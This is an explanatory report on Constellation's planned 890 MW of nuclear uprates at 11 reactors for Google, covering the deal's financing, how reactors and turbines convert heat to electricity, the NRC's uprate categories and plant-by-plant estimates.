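# The Google–Constellation nuclear uprates: how 11 existing reactors are to add 890 MW

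## What Google and Constellation agreed, and what an uprate is

An uprate is an increase in the power output of an existing nuclear reactor. Constellation Energy, the largest operator of nuclear plants in the United States, plans to add 890 megawatts (MW) of capacity through uprates at 11 reactors, roughly the output of one large new reactor. On October 6, 2026, Google agreed to buy the output of this added capacity for 20 years. The 11 reactors are at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and all of them already supply the regional grid. The companies expect the first of the new capacity in 2028 and the last before the end of 2032.

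Technology companies have signed a series of such deals over the past two years to secure electricity for their data centers. Constellation had earlier agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to serve Microsoft, and Google had contracted for the restart of NextEra Energy's Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. A presidential executive order also calls for 5 gigawatts (5,000 MW) of uprates at existing reactors. According to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026), the projects identified so far, restarts included, would meet 94% of that goal if all are completed.

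### The agreements

The contract for the 890 MW is a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output on agreed terms. It is the only part of the October announcement that adds generating capacity. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) describes the other terms. Google signed a 15-year agreement for a further 2,700 MW from existing plants, and Constellation chose Google Cloud and Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI software for businesses, under an expanded five-year technology alliance.

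The two power contracts total 3,590 MW, which is why the deal was reported as 3.6 gigawatts. About a quarter of that is new nuclear capacity, as Reuters noted in BNN Bloomberg's *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026). The other 2,700 MW comes from existing capacity and may not be nuclear. Google told reporters that it has no specific generation source behind it, and the 55 gigawatts that Constellation lists in *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future* include natural gas and oil plants as well as reactors, hydro, wind and solar.

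Constellation argues that steady income from the 2,700 MW contract keeps existing plants economically viable. The strength of this argument depends on how likely any of those plants were to close without Google's money.

In the technology alliance, Constellation is the customer. Google's global head of energy and power, Amanda Peterson Corio (2026), wrote in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* that Constellation will use Google's software to speed up the planning of uprates, streamline construction and optimize plant output. Corio gives no figures in megawatts or dollars for these gains. The companies also agreed on a framework for evaluating new clean generation, storage and demand response (in which customers cut their consumption when the grid is short of power). Under the framework, they will look for projects, mainly in the same region at first, but neither company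 has committed to build one.

### PJM and the shared grid

Both power contracts are for electricity in the region served by PJM Interconnection (PJM). PJM operates the high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity market in 13 states and Washington, DC, an area with about 67 million people. Power plants sell into that market, utilities and other suppliers buy from it, and PJM tells plants when to run so that supply matches demand from moment to moment.

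The output of the uprates will enter this shared grid, where nobody can tell it apart from the output of a gas plant or a wind farm. No private line will carry it from the reactors to a Google data center. Google will pay Constellation on agreed terms for what the added capacity produces, while its data centers draw electricity from the grid like any other large customer. The added supply is available to everyone in PJM, who in a sense also share the added demand, since Corio describes the uprates as "driven by Google's data center growth".

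### Who pays for what

Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in the uprates, though some press reports describe Google as "bankrolling" the work. Google's own wording is similar. Corio calls the arrangement "financing" for upgrades at the six plants and, in a statement that World Nuclear News quoted, refers to an agreement "to fund nuclear reactor uprates".

In Corio's fuller and more exact explanation, Google is the "anchor customer", whose commitment gives Constellation the long-term revenue certainty it needs to invest. Constellation raises and spends the money, and Google's payments for electricity are meant to earn it back over 20 years. Corio mentions no payment by Google toward construction, so "bankrolling" is fair only in the sense that the projects depend on Google's promise to buy. Neither company has disclosed the price of the electricity, so outsiders can't calculate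 Google's total payments or Constellation's likely profit. Corio also doesn't say who bears the loss if an uprate runs over budget or yields less power than planned.

A rough calculation shows why an assured buyer matters so much here. Suppose the 890 MW runs at a capacity factor of 90%, the capacity factor being actual output as a share of what constant full power would give. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual output is

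890 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 7.0 million megawatt-hours.

To repay $4.3 billion in equal yearly installments over 20 years, Constellation would need about $345 million a year at 5% interest, or about $438 million at 8%. Spread over the output, that is $49 or $62 per megawatt-hour. These figures are not estimates of Google's price. They leave out fuel, operating costs, taxes and profit, and they assume that Constellation spends all the money at once and that every uprate starts on the same day. The owner spends most of the money before the first sale, then needs decades of decent prices to recover it. A wholesale market doesn't guarantee those prices, but a 20-year contract with a very creditworthy buyer comes much closer to doing so. Lenders will usually charge less interest on a project that has such a contract.

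Three weeks after the Google announcement, the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan commitment of up to $5 billion for uprates and modernization. The department can finance up to 80% of the eligible costs of an uprate, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026), and describes the interest rates as attractive. In the example above, a change of three percentage points in the interest rate changes the cost by about $13 per megawatt-hour.

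The loan is still conditional, and its terms do not exactly match the Google deal. The US Department of Energy says Constellation must meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before the department signs the final documents and releases any money. The loan commitment also does not mean that Constellation has made a final decision to go ahead with any particular uprate. The plants on the department's list are in Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania. They include Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, where a separate contract with Amazon supports 190 MW of new capacity, and Clinton in Illinois, where one with Meta supports 30 MW. None is in New Jersey, although the commitment includes an option to cover more Constellation plants later.

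If the loan closes, two statements from October 6 will need some qualification. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, presented the collaboration as a model "funded by private entities". Constellation would still have to repay a federal loan, but much of the cash for construction could then come from the government. Corio, for Google, wrote that other grid customers will bear none of the costs. This is plausible for construction costs, because Constellation sells its power in a competitive market and cannot simply add its spending to household bills, as a regulated utility can with its regulator's consent. But the claim leaves out the risk that taxpayers take on when the government lends, and the effect of Google's growing demand on the prices that everyone in PJM pays.

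### How a reactor makes electricity

A nuclear plant is a steam engine heated by fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons in the reactor core. The flying fragments heat the fuel, and water flowing past the fuel carries the heat away. The plant uses this heat to make high-pressure steam, which expands through a turbine and spins a shaft that turns a generator to produce electricity. The steam then enters a condenser, where thousands of tubes carrying cool water from a river, a lake or a cooling tower turn it back into liquid. Pumps return this liquid, now called feedwater, to be boiled again.

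American plants do this in two ways. A boiling water reactor boils water inside the reactor vessel and sends the steam straight to the turbine. The steam is slightly radioactive, so the turbine needs shielding while the plant runs.

A pressurized water reactor keeps the water around the fuel at high enough pressure to stay liquid. This water is pumped through steam generators, large heat exchangers where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. That steam never touches the fuel, but the steam generators are another set of components that must handle any extra heat.

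Engineers describe the size of either type with two numbers. Thermal power, in megawatts thermal (MWt), is the heat that the reactor produces. Electrical output, in plain megawatts, is the electricity that the plant delivers. Efficiency connects them:

electrical output = thermal power × efficiency

For a large reactor in round numbers:

3,600 MWt × 0.33 ≈ 1,190 MW

The other roughly 2,410 MW leaves through the condenser as waste heat. Thermodynamics makes most of this loss unavoidable. Steam in these plants reaches about 285°C, and the condenser is only slightly warmer than the cooling water, so even an ideal heat engine operating between those temperatures could convert only about 45% of the heat into work. Friction, leaks, moisture in the steam and the plant's own pumps reduce that to about a third.

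The formula has two factors on its right-hand side, so there are two ways to raise the output of an existing plant.

- **More heat.** Raise thermal power by 7%, to 3,852 MWt, and at the same efficiency the plant delivers about 1,271 MW, a gain of 83 MW. Waste heat also rises by 7%, or about 170 MW, and the cooling water has to absorb it.
- **Better use of the same heat.** Keep the reactor at 3,600 MWt and raise efficiency from 33% to 34%, for instance with a better turbine. The plant then delivers 1,224 MW, a gain of 36 MW, and waste heat falls by the same 36 MW.

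An owner can do both at one plant. The combined gain, about 122 MW in this example, is slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains because the better turbine also gets more power from the additional steam.

### The categories of uprate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, sets a maximum thermal power in each reactor's license. An efficiency uprate gets more electricity from the same heat without changing that maximum. Raising the maximum requires a license amendment, which the NRC has to approve.

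The NRC sorts increases in licensed thermal power into three categories. Nuclear News' *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden* (2026) gives the percentages.

A measurement uncertainty recapture uprate raises a reactor's power by less than 2%. Operators calculate thermal power using the flow of feedwater, which meters cannot measure exactly, so they run the reactor slightly below the power level assumed in its safety analysis. More precise meters reduce the margin needed and let the reactor run closer to that level.

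A stretch uprate raises a reactor's power by about 2% to 7%, mostly within the plant's original design margins. An extended uprate raises it by more than about 7% and needs major equipment changes.

Applied to the 3,600 MWt reactor above, the categories work out as follows.

| Type of uprate | Change in licensed thermal power | Added electrical output |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | None | 36 MW for each percentage point of efficiency gained |
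| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | Under about 24 MW |
| Stretch | About 2% to 7% | About 24 to 83 MW |
| Extended | More than about 7% | More than about 83 MW |

The percentages refer to heat, while companies announce uprates in megawatts of electricity, and the two are easily confused. Constellation's June 2026 contract with Walmart, for example, supports a 30 MW uprate at Dresden, a two-reactor, 1,845 MW plant in Illinois. That is an increase of about 1.6%, and Nuclear News infers that it falls in the measurement uncertainty category. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the extra electricity comes from extra heat. Better turbines could add the same 30 MW without changing the licensed thermal power.

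If all 11 reactors in the Google deal were the size of the one in the example, measurement uncertainty uprates could add at most about 260 MW in total, less than a third of the 890 MW. An even split would require about 81 MW from each reactor, or nearly 7% more electricity. Better flow meters cannot provide that alone, so most of the new capacity has to come from larger increases in heat, more efficient turbines and related equipment, or both.

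## The six plants and their shares of the 890 MW

Four of the six plants are in Illinois, one is in Pennsylvania and one is in New Jersey. The Illinois plants will supply 450 MW, about half of the new capacity. Salem, in New Jersey, accounts for 97 MW. That leaves 343 MW for Pennsylvania, almost certainly all of it at Limerick, northwest of Philadelphia.

### Illinois

The Illinois plants are Braidwood, Byron, LaSalle and Quad Cities. Miller (2026), in *Roundup*, quotes a Crain's Chicago Business article that puts their combined uprates at 450 MW and the cost at $2 billion. Constellation puts the cost for all six plants at "more than" $4.3 billion, which leaves roughly $2.3 billion for Limerick and Salem. Based on these rounded figures, each added megawatt costs about $4.4 million in Illinois and $5.2 million at the other two plants.

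Each of the four plants has two reactors, so the 450 MW averages 56 MW per reactor. The split is probably uneven, because some of these reactors have had much larger uprates than others.

Constellation has two more plants in Illinois, Dresden and Clinton, but their uprates belong to the Walmart and Meta contracts. Clinton is also outside PJM, on the grid run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator. Including these two, Constellation has 11 reactors at six plants in Illinois alone, coincidentally the same numbers as in the three-state Google deal.

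Another set of Constellation contracts also involves about 890 MW. The American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* describes 920 MW of contracts that the company signed earlier in 2026, of which "roughly 890 MW" is existing output. The other 30 MW matches the size of the Dresden uprate. These contracts run for 15 to 20 years and start between 2029 and 2032, similar to the Google agreement, but their 890 MW adds no new power to the grid.

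### Limerick

Four of the six plants are in Illinois and one is in New Jersey, so only one can be in Pennsylvania. Constellation has two operating nuclear plants there, Limerick and Peach Bottom. The US Department of Energy lists Limerick, but not Peach Bottom, among the uprates that its conditional loan would support.

The department's total also fits. It expects nearly 1,100 MW from the eight plants on its list. Adding up the known pieces gives

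450 (four Illinois plants) + 343 (Limerick) + 190 (Calvert Cliffs) + 30 (Clinton) + 30 (Dresden) = 1,043 MW.

The sum is a little low for "nearly 1,100", but a larger project at one of the plants outside the Google deal could explain the difference. Salem is not on the list, and adding its 97 MW would raise the sum to 1,140 MW.

At an energy summit in Pittsburgh in July 2025, Constellation also announced that it would spend $2.4 billion to add 340 MW at Limerick, almost exactly the size of this uprate. The Google agreement therefore appears to provide a customer for an existing plan.

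The cost figures are less consistent than the capacity figures. Subtracting the Illinois figure from Constellation's total leaves $2.3 billion for Limerick and Salem together, slightly less than the $2.4 billion for Limerick alone. Rounding could explain part of the gap, since the total is a minimum and the Illinois figure is a round number. Constellation may also have revised its estimate since 2025. The split by state is too rough to use for estimating the cost at any single plant.

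An uprate of 340 MW would be large for Limerick, about 15% of its present output, but reactors of this kind can reach that level, as those at Peach Bottom have. The reactors at both plants were first licensed for 3,293 MWt each. Peach Bottom's are now licensed for 4,016 MWt each and Limerick's for 3,515 MWt. Raising Limerick's reactors to 4,016 MWt would increase their thermal power by about 14%, which would add about 330 MW of electricity at today's efficiency.

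### Salem and its two owners

Constellation owns 43% of Salem, and PSEG, the New Jersey energy company that operates the plant, owns the other 57%. Knapp (2026), in *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal*, reports that the upgrades will add an estimated 97 MW at Salem, "according to the company". That figure could be the gain for the whole plant or only Constellation's share.

If 97 MW is the plant's whole gain, Constellation's share is about 42 MW and PSEG's is about 55 MW. If 97 MW is only Constellation's 43% share, the plant gains about 226 MW, of which PSEG gets about 129 MW.

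PSEG has a figure of its own. In November 2026, PSEG's power-generating subsidiary was planning a 200 MW nuclear uprate, according to Howland (2026), in *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals*. PSEG also owns the Hope Creek reactor next to Salem and half of Peach Bottom, so the comparison with Constellation's figure works only if the 200 MW is all at Salem. On that assumption there are again two possibilities:

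| What the published figure means | Whole plant | Constellation's 43% | PSEG's 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation's 97 MW is the whole gain | 97 MW | 42 MW | 55 MW |
| Constellation's 97 MW is its own share | 226 MW | 97 MW | 129 MW |
| PSEG's 200 MW is the whole gain | 200 MW | 86 MW | 114 MW |
| PSEG's 200 MW is its own share | 351 MW | 151 MW | 200 MW |

The two middle rows are the closest pair, differing by 26 MW. Rounding could easily explain that gap, as could rating the plant at different times of year, since a plant delivers less in summer, when its cooling water is warm. The top row is hard to reconcile with any 200 MW project at Salem, unless the Google deal covers only part of that project.

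Two other facts suggest that the 97 MW is Constellation's share. Google's contract is with Constellation, which can sell only its own part of Salem's output, and PSEG is still looking for data center customers for its own power.

The job figures also suggest that Constellation leaves PSEG's side of Salem out of its totals. Constellation says the uprates will help sustain about 4,400 existing jobs. Illinois accounts for 3,600 of these, according to State Senator Sue Rezin, whom Miller quotes. That leaves 800 for Limerick and Salem together, fewer than the average of 900 at a single Illinois plant. Constellation probably counted the workers at Limerick but not PSEG's workers at Salem.

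The 97 MW is probably Constellation's share, though neither company's figure is conclusive. If it is Constellation's share, the uprates will add about 1,020 MW to the grid, more than the announcement suggests, and PSEG will be free to sell the extra 129 MW to someone else.

The same question applies to Quad Cities, where Constellation owns 75% and MidAmerican Energy, an Iowa utility, owns the rest. The 450 MW for Illinois may or may not include MidAmerican's share. Constellation owns all of Braidwood, Byron, LaSalle and Limerick.

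### The reactor left out

Each of the six plants has two operating reactors, 12 in total, but Corio and World Nuclear News both say the deal covers 11. The coverage of the deal doesn't identify the reactor left out, though the megawatt figures narrow the possibilities.

Both Limerick reactors are very likely in the deal. Getting 343 MW from just one would mean raising its output by about 30%, far more than any American uprate has achieved.

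Whether the Google deal includes one or both Salem reactors depends on what the 97 MW represents. If it is Constellation's share of a 226 MW gain for the whole plant, both reactors are probably included, since a single one would have to produce about 20% more. The missing reactor would then be one of the eight in Illinois. But 97 MW is also close to half of PSEG's 200 MW, so it could be the full gain at one Salem reactor, with the other left out of the deal. This seems less likely, because Constellation would then be counting megawatts that belong mostly to PSEG.

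One of the Salem reactors faces an extended outage to deal with degraded equipment, Howland reports, citing federal filings. Nothing in the reporting identifies it as the missing reactor, and a long shutdown can be a convenient time to install new equipment.

### The plants compared

The table below gives each plant's total capacity, rounded, and each reactor's licensed thermal power. The percentages under "earlier uprates" are increases in licensed thermal power, with the year of NRC approval. The NRC has renewed each of the 12 reactors' original 40-year licenses once, for a total of 60 years.

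| Plant | State | Reactor type | Net capacity now | Licensed thermal power, each reactor | Earlier uprates | End of 60-year license (Unit 1 / Unit 2) | To be added | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwood | Illinois | Pressurized water | 2,390 MW | 3,645 MWt | 5% (2001), 1.6% (2014) | 2046 / 2047 | Part of 450 MW | 5% on average in Illinois |
| Byron | Illinois | Pressurized water | 2,350 MW | 3,645 MWt | 5% (2001), 1.6% (2014) | 2044 / 2046 | Part of 450 MW | 5% on average in Illinois |
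| LaSalle | Illinois | Boiling water | 2,320 MW | 3,546 MWt | 5% (2000), 1.6% (2010) | 2042 / 2043 | Part of 450 MW | 5% on average in Illinois |
| Quad Cities | Illinois | Boiling water | 1,870 MW | 2,957 MWt | 17.8% (2001) | 2032 / 2032 | Part of 450 MW | 5% on average in Illinois |
| Limerick | Pennsylvania | Boiling water | 2,320 MW | 3,515 MWt | 5% (1995 and 1996), 1.6% (2011) | 2044 / 2049 | 343 MW, by subtraction | 15% |
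| Salem | New Jersey | Pressurized water | 2,300 MW | 3,459 MWt | 2% (Unit 1 only, 1986), 1.4% (2001) | 2036 / 2040 | 97 MW, or 226 MW if 97 MW is Constellation's share | 4%, or 10% |

Together the six plants can deliver about 13,550 MW today, so adding 890 MW is a gain of 6.6%. Google's contract lasts 20 years, but the 60-year license term at Quad Cities ends in December 2032, just as the last of the uprates are due.

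### Where room for growth remains

The largest uprates the NRC has approved raised a reactor's heat output to about 20% above its originally licensed level. That figure is a useful benchmark for the six plants, though some may not be able to reach it. Most of the increases near 20% have been at boiling water reactors.

By this measure, Quad Cities has little room left. Its 2001 uprate took it 17.8% above its originally licensed power, and raising that to 20% would add only about 36 MW of electricity across both reactors. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from more efficient turbines and related equipment.

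Limerick and LaSalle have used much less of their room for uprates. Both are boiling water plants that now run at 6.7% above their original thermal power. Exelon, Constellation's parent company until 2022, planned extended uprates at both plants but canceled them in 2013, when electricity prices were low. A similar uprate is now planned at Limerick.

It is less clear how much of LaSalle's potential increase the deal uses. Raising the plant to 20% above its originally licensed power would add about 290 MW, nearly two-thirds of the Illinois total, and leave only 160 MW for the other three plants. If Constellation has instead spread the 450 MW evenly, most of LaSalle's potential increase will remain unused after 2032. A plant-by-plant breakdown for Illinois would show how much more Constellation could offer the next customer.

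Braidwood and Byron are 6.9% above their original thermal power. In theory, they have more room for further increases than Quad Cities, but their steam generators could limit how much of it they can use.

Salem has had the smallest uprates of the six plants. Unit 1 is 3.6% above its original licensed power and Unit 2 only 1.4%. Braidwood and Byron have Westinghouse reactors of a similar design, and bringing Salem up to their thermal power would add about 124 MW, enough for the published gain of 97 MW. If 97 MW is only Constellation's share, the project is much more ambitious, because the full gain would be 226 MW. The remaining 100 MW or so would have to come from better turbines, still more heat or both.

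The dates in the table show how long the owners left this room unused. Every uprate at these plants since 2001 has been a measurement uncertainty recapture. Plumer and Elliott (2026) report in *A New Trend in Nuclear Energy* that many American operators carried out uprates in the 1990s and 2000s, but that interest faded as electricity demand leveled off and nuclear plants struggled financially. Constellation's Joe Dominguez told them that such projects "require a different price point than the market trades at". The new uprates are planned now because Google is willing to pay more than wholesale prices.

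Energy experts told Plumer and Elliott that fewer than two dozen of the country's 94 operating reactors have exhausted their potential for uprates. Companies and analysts estimate that uprates could still add 6,000 to 8,000 MW nationally, and the Google deal would use 11% to 15% of that. James Krellenstein, who runs the nuclear start-up Alva Energy, described the current round of uprates as "on the tinier side". That description fits the Illinois uprates, which average 5%, but not Limerick, which supplies more than a third of the 890 MW.

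## More electricity from the same heat

An efficiency uprate improves the machinery that turns a reactor's steam into electricity, mainly the turbine, without changing the reactor itself. Constellation is doing this at Byron now and plans to start at Braidwood in spring 2027. These projects are the best-documented equipment work at the six plants. Constellation expects them to add about 40 MW per reactor, a gain of a little over 3%.

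### Where a turbine loses energy

A large nuclear turbine consists of several turbines on one shaft. At Byron, the steam from each reactor passes through one high-pressure turbine and then divides among three low-pressure turbines, which exhaust into the condenser. Along the way, the steam's pressure falls from nearly 70 times atmospheric pressure to about one-twentieth of it. Inside each turbine, rows of fixed blades speed up the steam and aim it at rows of moving blades, which turn the shaft.

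Steam loses some energy at the turbine blades, where it drags along their surfaces and forms eddies near their roots and tips. Both effects turn useful motion back into heat. Engineers now model the flow in three dimensions and curve each blade to reduce these eddies.

Other steam slips past the blades without doing any work. The moving parts need a small gap around them, and seals with rows of thin teeth limit the leak through it. The teeth wear down over the years as the shaft vibrates and the casing bends with heat. A new rotor comes with new seals, so part of the gain from replacing an old turbine is output that the plant had lost to wear.

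Moisture is a bigger problem in nuclear plants than in coal plants. A coal plant heats its steam far above the boiling point, but the steam from these reactors is at the boiling point or barely above it, so droplets form as soon as it expands. By the end of the high-pressure turbine, more than a tenth of the steam's mass has turned to water. The droplets move more slowly than the steam and hit the backs of the moving blades, which slows the rotor and erodes the metal. An old rule of thumb is that each 1% of moisture lowers the efficiency of a row of blades by about 1%.

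For this reason, plants put moisture separators between the high-pressure and low-pressure turbines. The steam zigzags between bent metal plates, and the heavier droplets hit the plates and drain away. In many plants, hot tubes then reheat the dried steam. New plates catch more of the water, and new tubes restore heating that the plant has lost to leaks and blockages.

The steam is still moving fast when it leaves the last row of blades, and the condenser makes no use of that motion. The energy lost per kilogram is half the square of the speed. At 250 meters per second, for example, it is 31.25 kilojoules per kilogram, and a reactor of Byron's size sends roughly 1,100 kilograms of steam to the condenser every second. Suppose that longer last blades enlarge the exhaust area by 20%. The same steam then leaves at about 208 meters per second, and the loss falls by 30.6%:

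0.306 × 31.25 kJ/kg × 1,100 kg/s ≈ 10,500 kW, or 10.5 MW.

A turbine's exhaust area has to suit its steam flow. *Blades-in turbine inspections at Quad Cities set new benchmark for Constellation* (Myers and Campbell, 2025) reports that the last blades are 48 inches long at Quad Cities and 56 inches at Peach Bottom. If the rest of the turbine scales with the blades, Peach Bottom's has 36% more exhaust area than Quad Cities', and its reactors' licensed thermal power is also 36% higher.

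The final limit is the pressure in the condenser. Steam condenses at a pressure of about 5.6 kilopascals at 35°C and 9.6 kilopascals at 45°C. Lower pressure lets the steam expand further and do more work before it leaves the turbine. Clean condenser tubes and airtight joints help lower the pressure, but the steam must stay warmer than the cooling water.

### Why summer changes the gain

Byron's cooling water comes from cooling towers, so its temperature follows the heat and humidity of the air. Braidwood uses a lake, which warms more slowly and stays warm longer.

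If the condensing temperature rises from 35°C to 45°C, the ideal efficiency for steam at 285°C falls from 44.8% to 43.0%, a relative loss of 4%. Each of Byron's reactors delivers about 1,170 MW, so a proportional loss would be about 47 MW, more than Constellation expects to gain from the reactor's new turbines. The actual loss is usually somewhat smaller, because steam at higher pressure is denser and leaves the last blades more slowly, which reduces the exhaust loss.

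For the same reason, a larger exhaust helps less in summer. In the example above, the steam at 45°C would leave the original blades at about 152 meters per second instead of 250, so the 20% larger exhaust would save about 4 MW instead of 10.5 MW. Better blade shapes and tighter seals save about the same amount all year, so the total gain shrinks in hot weather but does not disappear.

Constellation's announcements about Byron and Braidwood do not specify a season for the added megawatts. The omission matters because demand in PJM usually peaks in summer.

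### Braidwood and Byron

Byron's two pressurized water reactors began commercial operation in 1985 and 1987 and Braidwood's two in 1988, according to World Nuclear News' *Reprieved Illinois plants to be uprated*. Constellation (2023) announced in February that it would spend $800 million to replace the main turbines at both plants and add about 135 MW. Joe Dominguez said the plants would generate more energy "with the same amount of fuel and land", which describes an efficiency uprate.

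The expected gain has since grown to 158 MW, according to the Miami Herald's *As data centers seek more power, Constellation launches nuclear plant upgrades* (May 2026). Constellation had probably raised its estimate by April 2025, when Shaw Local's *Byron’s 50-year-old nuclear plant to undergo $355M project to increase power output* reported a gain of 79 to 80 MW at Byron alone. The same gain at Braidwood would bring the total to nearly 160 MW.

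The gain in efficiency is the added electricity per reactor divided by the licensed thermal power, which is given as 3,645 MWt in the NRC's *Byron Station, Unit 1*.

| Estimate | Added output | Per reactor | Gain in efficiency | Cost per added MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plants, 2023 | 135 MW | 34 MW | 0.9 percentage points | $5.9 million |
| Byron only, 2025 | 80 MW | 40 MW | 1.1 percentage points | $4.4 million |
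| Both plants, 2026 | 158 MW | 40 MW | 1.1 percentage points | $5.1 million |

At Byron, output would rise from 2,347 MW to about 2,427 MW, and efficiency from 32.2% to 33.3%. The new blades turn the shaft with more force, so the generator can produce more current. The shaft's speed stays at 1,800 revolutions per minute because it is fixed by the grid's frequency of 60 cycles per second. Constellation is also upgrading Byron's electrical equipment to carry the extra power.

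The two plants have almost identical reactors and should see similar gains, but Byron accounts for $355 million of the $800 million budget, which leaves $445 million for Braidwood. That remainder may include shared engineering costs or other work that the Byron figure leaves out. Constellation also expects the project to extend the life of the plant and its equipment. An owner that needed to replace worn turbines anyway would attribute only part of the cost to the added power.

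Dwayne Pickett, a Constellation vice president, told reporters in 2026 that the company was paying for the uprates with its own money, "non-ratepayer money or taxpayer money". But in 2023 the company wrote that a federal tax credit for new carbon-free electricity "helps make these investments economic". If Constellation claims the credit, taxpayers are helping to pay for the uprates.

### Progress so far

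Byron is replacing three low-pressure turbines and one high-pressure turbine for each of its two reactors. One turbine arrived in December 2025 on a 300-foot trailer, and Shaw Local (2025) reported that crews had to raise traffic lights and wires to let it pass.

The work began in March 2026. Crews installed new low-pressure turbines at Byron 1 during its spring refueling outage, according to Super Hits 93.5's *Byron Nuclear Plant Completes Major Upgrade Work*. Constellation planned to continue the project with turbine work at Byron 2 in the fall of 2026 and new high-pressure turbines for the two units in 2027 and 2028. None of the coverage confirms that the fall work took place.

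Each reactor refuels every 18 months, which explains this sequence. Byron 1 has outages in spring 2026 and fall 2027, and Byron 2 has them in fall 2026 and spring 2028. These four outages are the construction windows that Constellation described in 2025, when it expected to finish Byron in 2029. The completion date is now 2028.

Constellation has not started work at Braidwood, where it plans to begin in spring 2027 and finish in 2029. One of the plant's reactors refueled in spring 2026, and its next two outages should fall in autumn 2027 and spring 2029. If the other refuels in spring 2027 and autumn 2028, Braidwood will also have four outages in which to do the work. The Miami Herald's statement that Constellation "has spent $800 million" is premature because most of the installation is still to come.

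Byron 1 is the only one of the four reactors with a confirmed turbine installation. Neither Constellation nor the local coverage gives a measured gain for it. It still lacks its new high-pressure turbine, so it has probably gained only part of the expected 40 MW.

Installing the turbines also means losing some output. NukeWorker, a website for nuclear workers, lists Byron 1's March outage at 31 days, compared with an average of 19 days for the reactor's outages. If the turbine work caused the whole difference, the reactor lost about 340,000 megawatt-hours over the 12 extra days, which an extra 40 MW would take roughly a year to produce. That loss is small for equipment that should run for decades, but it is a good reason to install turbines during refueling outages, when the reactor has to shut down anyway.

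### What digital controls contribute

Control systems regulate the steam valves, pumps and reactor, and protection systems shut the reactor down when a measurement crosses a safety limit. Replacing old analog equipment with digital systems can prevent unplanned shutdowns, help technicians find faults sooner and keep the plant steadier near full power. These improvements raise the plant's annual output rather than its capacity, since the replacement does not make steam or reduce the energy lost in a turbine.

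At Limerick, which can deliver 2,317 MW, raising the capacity factor by one percentage point would add as much energy over a year as 23 MW of continuous output. The plant's maximum output would stay the same.

In January 2026, Constellation (2026) announced NRC approval for a $167 million digital modernization of Limerick's main control and protection systems. The US Department of Energy supports the project as the first large-scale demonstration of digital safety systems at an operating American nuclear plant. Constellation plans to install the equipment in phases during refueling outages. The company says the aims are reliability, better diagnostics and protection against cyberattacks.

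Constellation includes this modernization in a $5.1 billion Pennsylvania investment program meant to add 1,200 MW, but attributes none of that capacity to the new controls. Nearly all of it would come from restarting the Three Mile Island reactor (835 MW) and uprating Limerick (340 MW). Constellation applied to the NRC for the digital project in 2022, three years before it announced the uprate.

The new controls may still help with the uprate, because a reactor running at higher power needs new alarm and shutdown settings, which may be easier to change in a digital system. But engineers have adjusted analog systems for many earlier uprates. Limerick's digital upgrade is best understood as a reliability project separate from the uprate.

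### How well Google's description fits

Corio, for Google, wrote that an uprate "modernizes turbines, steam generators, and digital control systems". This is a reasonable general list of equipment that an uprate might involve. Miller quotes Crain's applying the same list to all four Illinois plants, which cannot be right because LaSalle and Quad Cities have boiling water reactors, which have no steam generators. Limerick's reactors have none either. These three plants have six of the 12 reactors, so the list is wrong about steam generators for at least five of the 11 in the deal.

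The table compares Google's list with the work that Constellation and the press have described at each plant.

| Plant | Turbines | Steam generators | Digital controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron | Replacement under way | Present, but no replacement specified | No work specified |
| Braidwood | Replacement to start in 2027 | Present, but no replacement specified | No work specified |
| LaSalle | No work specified | None | No work specified |
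| Quad Cities | Low-pressure turbines already replaced | None | No work specified |
| Limerick | No work specified | None | $167 million upgrade, with no added megawatts attributed to it |
| Salem | No work specified | Present, but no replacement specified | No work specified |

New steam generators could raise electrical output at the pressurized water plants. With more surface area for heat to cross, they can deliver higher-pressure steam from the same reactor water, and the turbine can get more work from that steam. But replacing steam generators is a much larger job than replacing turbine rotors, and the published plans for Byron and Braidwood do not include it.

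Constellation has probably already made some of the easiest gains at Quad Cities. Myers and Campbell write that the company decided more than 15 years ago to install new low-pressure turbines at three of its boiling water plants, including Quad Cities. Replacing these turbines again would probably add less output than replacing the older ones did.

Even if new turbines added 40 MW at all 11 reactors, the total would be 440 MW, about half of the 890 MW. The shortfall is clearest at Limerick, where gaining 343 MW without more heat would require raising efficiency from 33% to nearly 38%, more than four times the improvement planned at Byron. Most of Limerick's new power will have to come from increasing the thermal power of each core, which is the measure that matters for the license.

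## More heat from the same reactor

Most reactors could produce more heat than their licenses allow. Operators control the rate of fission with control rods and, in a boiling water reactor, with the flow of water through the core. Many plants also have pumps and pipes with spare capacity. The licensed maximum comes from a safety analysis, in which the owner has to show that the fuel, pipes and emergency systems would cope with an accident that began at full licensed power. To raise the limit, the owner has to show the same thing at the higher power.

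### Measuring the heat more precisely

No instrument measures a reactor's thermal power directly. Neutron detectors follow it from moment to moment, but their readings drift as the fuel ages, so plants regularly calibrate them against a heat balance:

thermal power ≈ feedwater flow × energy gained by each kilogram of water

The energy gained depends on the temperature of the feedwater and the pressure of the steam. In round numbers for Byron, a kilogram of feedwater arrives at about 230°C and gains 1,785 kilojoules as it turns to steam, and about 2,042 kilograms flow through the steam generators every second:

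2,042 kg/s × 1,785 kJ/kg ≈ 3,645,000 kW, or 3,645 MWt.

(Only a little over half of this steam reaches the condenser. Most of the rest reheats other steam and warms the feedwater.) A 1% error in the flow changes the calculated thermal power by 1%, or 36 MWt. A 1°C error in the feedwater temperature changes it by only about a quarter of a percent, so the flow meter matters most.

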